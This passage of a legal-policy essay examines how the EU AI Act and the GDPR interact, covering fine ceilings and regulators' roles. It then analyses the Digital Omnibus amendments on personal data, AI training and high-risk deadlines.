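Wiewiórowski made the November forecast, according to *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year* (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025). An EU official made the March forecast and promised practical examples of compliance, according to *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The June estimate is from IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. In early December 2026 the Commission and the Board still appeared not to have published a draft. Even if they publish one this month,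 there will be no time for a proper consultation before the end of the year. The guidelines were not supposed to wait for the amendments to the AI Act, but those amendments have been in force since July.

The planned subjects include transparency and risk assessment, where duties under the two laws overlap. For example, both laws may require an employer to tell applicants about the CV-screening tool. A public authority that uses a high-risk system may have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights under the AI Act and its risks to personal data under the GDPR. The AI Act's registration form for such authorities includes a summary of each assessment. Guidelines could explain how far one document can cover both assessments.

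The EDPB finished its guidelines on the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and illegal content, in September 2026. It could adopt those alone, but the AI guidelines also need the Commission's agreement. That may partly explain why the AI guidelines are delayed, though neither body has confirmed this. More than two years after the AI Act entered into force, companies still have no shared official interpretation of how it and the GDPR apply together, which is the kind of grey area Talus warned about when she was elected.

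### Comparing the fines

In San Francisco in May 2024, Talus warned against directly equating the maximum fines under the AI Act and the GDPR, which are 7% and 4% of worldwide annual turnover respectively. According to LexisNexis' summary of her remarks, *EDPB chair clarifies EU AI Act-GDPR alignment* (2024), she called the AI Act's penalties "a very significant deterrent" but said the 7% maximum applies only to banned uses, such as social scoring or emotion recognition at work.

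The table gives the limits for a company with a turnover of €1 billion. Each limit is the fixed sum or the percentage, whichever is higher.

| Breach | Limit in the law | Ceiling for this company |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: banned practice | €35 million or 7% | €70 million |
| AI Act: high-risk duties | €15 million or 3% | €30 million |
| GDPR: principles, legal basis or people's rights | €20 million or 4% | €40 million |
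| GDPR: other controller duties, such as security | €10 million or 2% | €20 million |

For all four types of breach, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million.

Talus's warning is correct. A company that uses personal data without a legal basis risks a larger fine than one that breaks the rules for high-risk systems, so the AI Act is not always the stricter law. But if the company's tool violated the high-risk duties and also lacked a legal basis under the GDPR, the two maximum fines would total €70 million, the same as the maximum for a banned practice.

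The total would probably be lower in practice, since fines must be proportionate and regulators rarely impose the maximum. Under the preamble to the 2026 amendments, authorities dealing with AI built into very large platforms should take account of fines that others have already imposed for the same conduct. They can do this only if they know about each other's cases.

The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on companies under its supervision that refuse to cooperate or ignore its orders. The limit is 5% of average daily turnover, which for this company would be about €137,000 a day.

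### Objections to a larger role

**Data protection authorities disagree among themselves.** Norway and Ireland differed over Meta's advertising, and Hamburg's authority and the Board differed over whether models contain personal data. Critics may doubt that authorities who cannot agree on their own law would make enforcement of another law more consistent. The authorities do have a procedure for reaching a common position, which produced the opinion on AI models within four months. However, the opinion leaves many questions to case-by-case assessment, so authorities can accept the same criteria and still reach different results. The objection therefore has some force against Talus's hope for the same outcome everywhere, but it would also apply to other national regulators, which have less practice in settling such disputes.

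**They lack technical staff.** Guido Scorza, then a member of the Italian authority, told the Washington conference that public bodies, at least in Italy, struggle to match the pay and careers that private companies offer technical experts. Even a large authority like Ireland's is under pressure. It had 295 staff in 2025, when complaints rose by 45% (McGinley, Brennan and colleagues, 2026, *DPC Publishes Annual Report for 2025*). But any other public regulator would face the same competition, and some data protection authorities have already built up teams, such as CNIL's specialist AI department. The shortage is a good reason to fund any new tasks these authorities are given, but it does little to justify choosing an agency that has to hire everyone from scratch.

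**Data protection authorities may take too narrow a view of product safety.** Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, contrasts the AI Act's product-safety logic with the GDPR's direct protection of a fundamental right. A regulator used to checking whether organisations may process personal data could pay too little attention to whether a system works. For example, an exam-marking system can comply with all data protection rules and still give students the wrong grades.

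The Act leaves medical devices, lifts and most banking AI to specialised regulators. The case for data protection authorities is strong for police, border and court systems, where independence from the government and experience with fundamental rights matter a great deal. It is weaker for education and recruitment, where errors can harm people without any misuse of data. A data protection authority could supervise these systems well if it hired people who can test AI, but a labour or education regulator would also bring relevant knowledge of its own.

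## How far the rules may be simplified

Talus supports changes that cut paperwork and opposes those that reduce people's protection. She has applied this test to both halves of the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. The half that amends the AI Act became law in July 2026, while the half that amends the GDPR is still under negotiation.

Shortly before the Commission published the package, Talus warned that it risked overreaching on sensitive data, according to MLex's *EU's proposed GDPR changes draw criticism from privacy watchdog*. She told Bloomberg on 9 April 2026 that the proposed new definition of personal data would go beyond the case law and create legal uncertainty.

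The Board and the EDPS had set out their detailed position on the GDPR proposal in a joint opinion that February. The press release, EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, lists several changes they support:

- a higher risk threshold for reporting a data breach to the authority, and more time to report it;
- common templates for breach reports and impact assessments;
- a single EU-wide concept of scientific research;
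- a new exception for biometric identity checks, such as a fingerprint scan, if the person alone controls the means of verification.

The biometric exception relaxes the ban on processing sensitive data, so it does more than cut paperwork. Talus's line therefore depends on whether people lose protection, which can be a matter of judgement. For example, the Commission wanted to help controllers deal with abuse of people's requests to see their own data. The Board and the EDPS agreed with the aim, but said that a request should not count as abusive just because the person has a purpose other than data protection. A rejected job applicant might, for instance, want the data to prepare a discrimination claim.

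### The definition of personal data

The GDPR's current definition of personal data does not make it obvious whose ability to identify people matters. Suppose a hospital pseudonymises its patients' records by replacing names with codes, keeps the key, and gives the records to an AI developer. The hospital can still identify every patient, but the developer may not be able to.

The Court of Justice ruled on a similar case, *EDPS v SRB*, in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. It passed coded comments to the consultancy Deloitte and kept the key. Some of the people complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte, and the EDPS agreed with them. Three points in the judgment matter here:

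1. Pseudonymised data are not automatically personal data for everyone. If a recipient has no means that it is reasonably likely to use to identify the people, the data may not be personal for that recipient.
2. The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte when it collected the comments, because the SRB itself could identify them.
3. Data that seem impersonal to their holder can become personal if the holder passes them to someone who can identify the people. They are then personal data for the recipient and, indirectly, for the holder.

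The Commission presented its proposal as a way to write the Court's approach into the GDPR. Millendorf notes in *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation* that the proposal would add three sentences to the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for everyone merely because someone can identify the person it relates to. It would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person with means it is reasonably likely to use. And it would not become personal for that organisation merely because a potential later recipient could. The Commission also wanted the power to specify when pseudonymised data stop being personal.

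The Board and the EDPS urged legislators to reject the new definition. They said it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data, and that the Commission should not decide what falls outside the law.

Talus's claim that the definition goes beyond the case law is convincing for its third sentence but not its first, which closely follows the judgment. Suppose the developer sells the hospital's records to an insurer that can match them with its own files. The records are then personal data for both companies under the case law, but the developer could rely on the third sentence to argue that the GDPR never applied to it. The Commission's defenders could reply that the sentence concerns only potential recipients, not actual ones, but the wording is unclear on this, which supports her point about legal uncertainty.

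The legal scholar Barczentewicz defends the narrower definition in *Podcast with Eric Seufert on the EU's GDPR/AI reform package*. He points out that the test is objective, since authorities can check whether a company lacks the means to identify people. He also expects it to encourage companies to hold only data they cannot link to individuals. That incentive is an advantage, but the judgment already provides much of it without the third sentence.

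The member states in the Council of the EU dropped the new definition in their first compromise text in February 2026. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) and noted that the Commission's proposed powers over pseudonymisation had also been removed. A September draft brought back part of the idea. Tar (2026) reports in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* that this draft left the general definition unchanged but treated pseudonymised data as not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual.

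The Council's final negotiating position, from October, also keeps the definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation. The Board would help explain how to apply them. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, Rudl (2026) says that the definition only appears unchanged and that the new rules are meant to make AI training easier.

### Legitimate interest for AI training

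The Commission also proposed a new Article 88c, which would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. People's rights could still override that interest, and the proposal listed safeguards, including an unconditional right to object.

The Board and the EDPS considered the article unnecessary because the Board's 2024 opinion on AI models already allows companies to use this legal basis in some cases. But that opinion doesn't bind the courts, whereas an article in the GDPR would. The article would rule out the argument that training always requires consent, even if it left the rest of the test unchanged.

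The Council changed its position on the article twice. Its second compromise, in April 2026, rejected the article, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the matter as settled. The September draft restored it, and the October position includes it as Article 88bis. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) says that the new article refers to the GDPR's existing provision on legitimate interest.

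People disagree about what the article means. noyb says that it would make processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, and that its only safeguards are references to existing rights and duties. That reading is too strong if the reference to the existing provision brings in the full balancing test, because a company would still have to show that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. If courts read the article as settling the balance in the company's favour, it would be a major change to the GDPR. The legislators could remove the doubt by stating that the balancing test applies in full.

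### Leftover sensitive data

The Commission proposed an exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system or its training set despite efforts to keep them out. The developer would have to remove any such data it found. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to stop the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties.

The Board and the EDPS welcomed the aim, but wanted a clearer scope and safeguards throughout the system's life. A statutory exception would be a firmer basis than the analogy with search engines in the Board's draft guidelines on web scraping. It would also make it harder to claim that developers are breaking the law simply because they cannot filter their data perfectly.

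Latvia objected to the exception in written comments published in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). It argued that a special rule for one technology could undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality, which Talus cites to explain why the law already covers AI. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council still kept a provision on sensitive data in AI training, with new safeguards.

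### The GDPR proposal in December 2026

None of these changes to the GDPR is law yet. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, but noyb lists Germany among the supporters.

Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the parts on the GDPR and online privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and will then negotiate the final text with the Council and the Commission. Until they agree, companies that train AI must follow the current GDPR.

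### Changes to the AI Act

The AI half of the package moved faster because the first high-risk deadline was approaching. The table compares the Commission's proposal with the law as adopted.

| Subject | Proposal of November 2025 | Law as adopted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data to detect bias | Allowed for any AI system or model where "necessary" | Allowed for high-risk and other systems where "strictly necessary" |
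| Registration of Annex III systems that the provider considers not high-risk | No longer required | Some registration requirements simplified |
| AI literacy | The Commission and member states encourage companies to train staff | Companies keep a duty to support their staff's knowledge |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses | Six months after the Commission confirms that support is ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
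| High-risk duties for Annex I products | Twelve months after such a decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

**Bias detection.** To check whether the CV-screening tool ranks applicants from an ethnic minority too low, the vendor may need to know applicants' ethnicity. The original AI Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems and only where strictly necessary. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* supported extending the permission, because undetected bias can harm many people and no list of high-risk uses can be complete. But it asked legislators to restore the word "strictly" and, for systems that are not high-risk, to require a sufficiently serious risk of harm from bias.

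IAPP reported in June that the legislators had restored the word "strictly". Stephan Geering, a privacy officer at the education software company Blackboard, still told an IAPP conference that "the balance isn't quite right yet".

Under the original Act, a provider that decides its recruitment tool isn't high-risk must still register it in a public database and give its reasons. The Board and the EDPS wanted to keep this duty so that buyers, the public and regulators could check the claim. They warned that removing the duty would make providers more likely to claim the exemption without good grounds. They also pointed out that removing it would save little. The Commission estimated savings of €100 a year for each of at most 1,485 companies, or €148,500 in total.

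Talus's colleagues defended this paperwork because it protects people. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* says the agreed text simplified some registration requirements. The Board and the EDPS also questioned lighter duties for smaller companies, since a firm with few employees can sell an AI system that affects very many people.

The two bodies thought that merely encouraging companies to train their staff would defeat the purpose of the AI literacy duty. They suggested that regulators instead publish guidance on how to meet it. The final law partly follows their advice, because companies still have their own duty.

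The Board and the EDPS accepted that some reasons for the delay were at least partly objective. They worried about its effect on people's rights, and doubted that a moving deadline would give companies legal certainty. The legislators solved the problem of certainty by choosing fixed dates, but these were the latest dates in the proposal. They did not take up the suggestion to keep the original timetable for some high-risk duties, such as transparency.

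The delay also widens the exemption for systems already on the market, which the two bodies had opposed since 2021. A vendor that first sells its CV-screening tool in November 2027 will now qualify for the exemption.

### Data protection and innovation

Talus says data protection and AI innovation are compatible, but the strength of her claim varies. In December 2024 she said the Board wanted to support responsible AI innovation. In February 2025 she called the GDPR "a legal framework that promotes responsible innovation", quoted in National Law Review's *EDPB Adopts Statement on Age Assurance and Creates a Task Force* (2025). In the January 2026 press release from the EDPB and EDPS, she said innovation and efficiency "can coexist with maintaining accountability of AI providers".

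It is easy to show that the GDPR and innovation can coexist, since companies sell AI products across the EU and the Irish authority's contacts with them have mostly ended in recommendations. It is much harder to show that the GDPR promotes innovation, because this requires a comparison with what companies would have built without it, which none of the three statements includes.

A possible explanation is that people and businesses invest in markets where the rules are clear, protection is dependable and enforcement is predictable, as Berjon argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*. On this view, good regulation helps innovation, provided the rules are clear.

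The Board adopted the Helsinki Statement on 2 July 2025 to make compliance easier without changing the GDPR. In it, the Board promised clearer guidance, more support for organisations and more consistent enforcement. According to the Datenschutzkonferenz, Talus described this work to the German authorities in November 2026. She said regulators should help organisations early, so that they can build data protection into their processes, and that public consultations make guidelines more practical.

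This approach avoids the risk that reforming the GDPR will weaken people's rights. It can also deliver results sooner than legislation, at least when the Board keeps to its timetable. But it leaves the authorities in charge of interpreting the law, and some critics see their interpretations as the main problem.

### Criticism from industry and legal scholars

Barczentewicz argues that regulators interpret the GDPR too broadly and give too little weight to economic growth. He says founders abandon products because lawyers call them too risky, and small companies avoid expanding into countries where regulators may read the law differently. He thinks some authorities could make large language models practically illegal by arguing that people did not expect companies to train on their data and that training sets always contain some sensitive data. He believes the Board kept its 2024 opinion vague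 to leave that option open.

He therefore doubts that the Digital Omnibus will achieve much, since the same authorities will interpret the new text. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) similarly complains that the Council's changes give more power to regulators with "maximalist readings". The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv) also says, in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, that the reform has moved in the wrong direction.

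Much of Barczentewicz's evidence is plausible examples rather than measurements, and he concedes that the cost of products that never launch is hard to measure. The Board also accepts, in its draft guidelines of July 2026, that a company can generally train a text model on public data if it takes suitable precautions, which counts against his fear of a practical ban. His point about uncertainty is stronger. A company that cannot predict how a regulator will apply a case-by-case test may drop a lawful project, and official statistics will not record that decision.

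### Criticism from digital rights groups and trade unions

Digital rights groups think that even the Council's version goes too far. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), EDRi called on legislators to reject the whole package. noyb argues that easier access to personal data would mainly help large American companies, which already hold huge amounts of it, while most European firms lack both the data and the capital to compete.

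The clearest practical evidence concerns people's access to their own data. *Digitaler Omnibus* reports that Uber drivers have used GDPR access requests to defend their rights as workers (Turki, 2026). It also describes a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. The Uber case shows what people could lose if employers were able to refuse such requests as abusive, but not how often they would do so.

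noyb's economic argument is plausible but also lacks figures. The Commission could have tested the claims of both sides, but it proposed the package without a full impact assessment.
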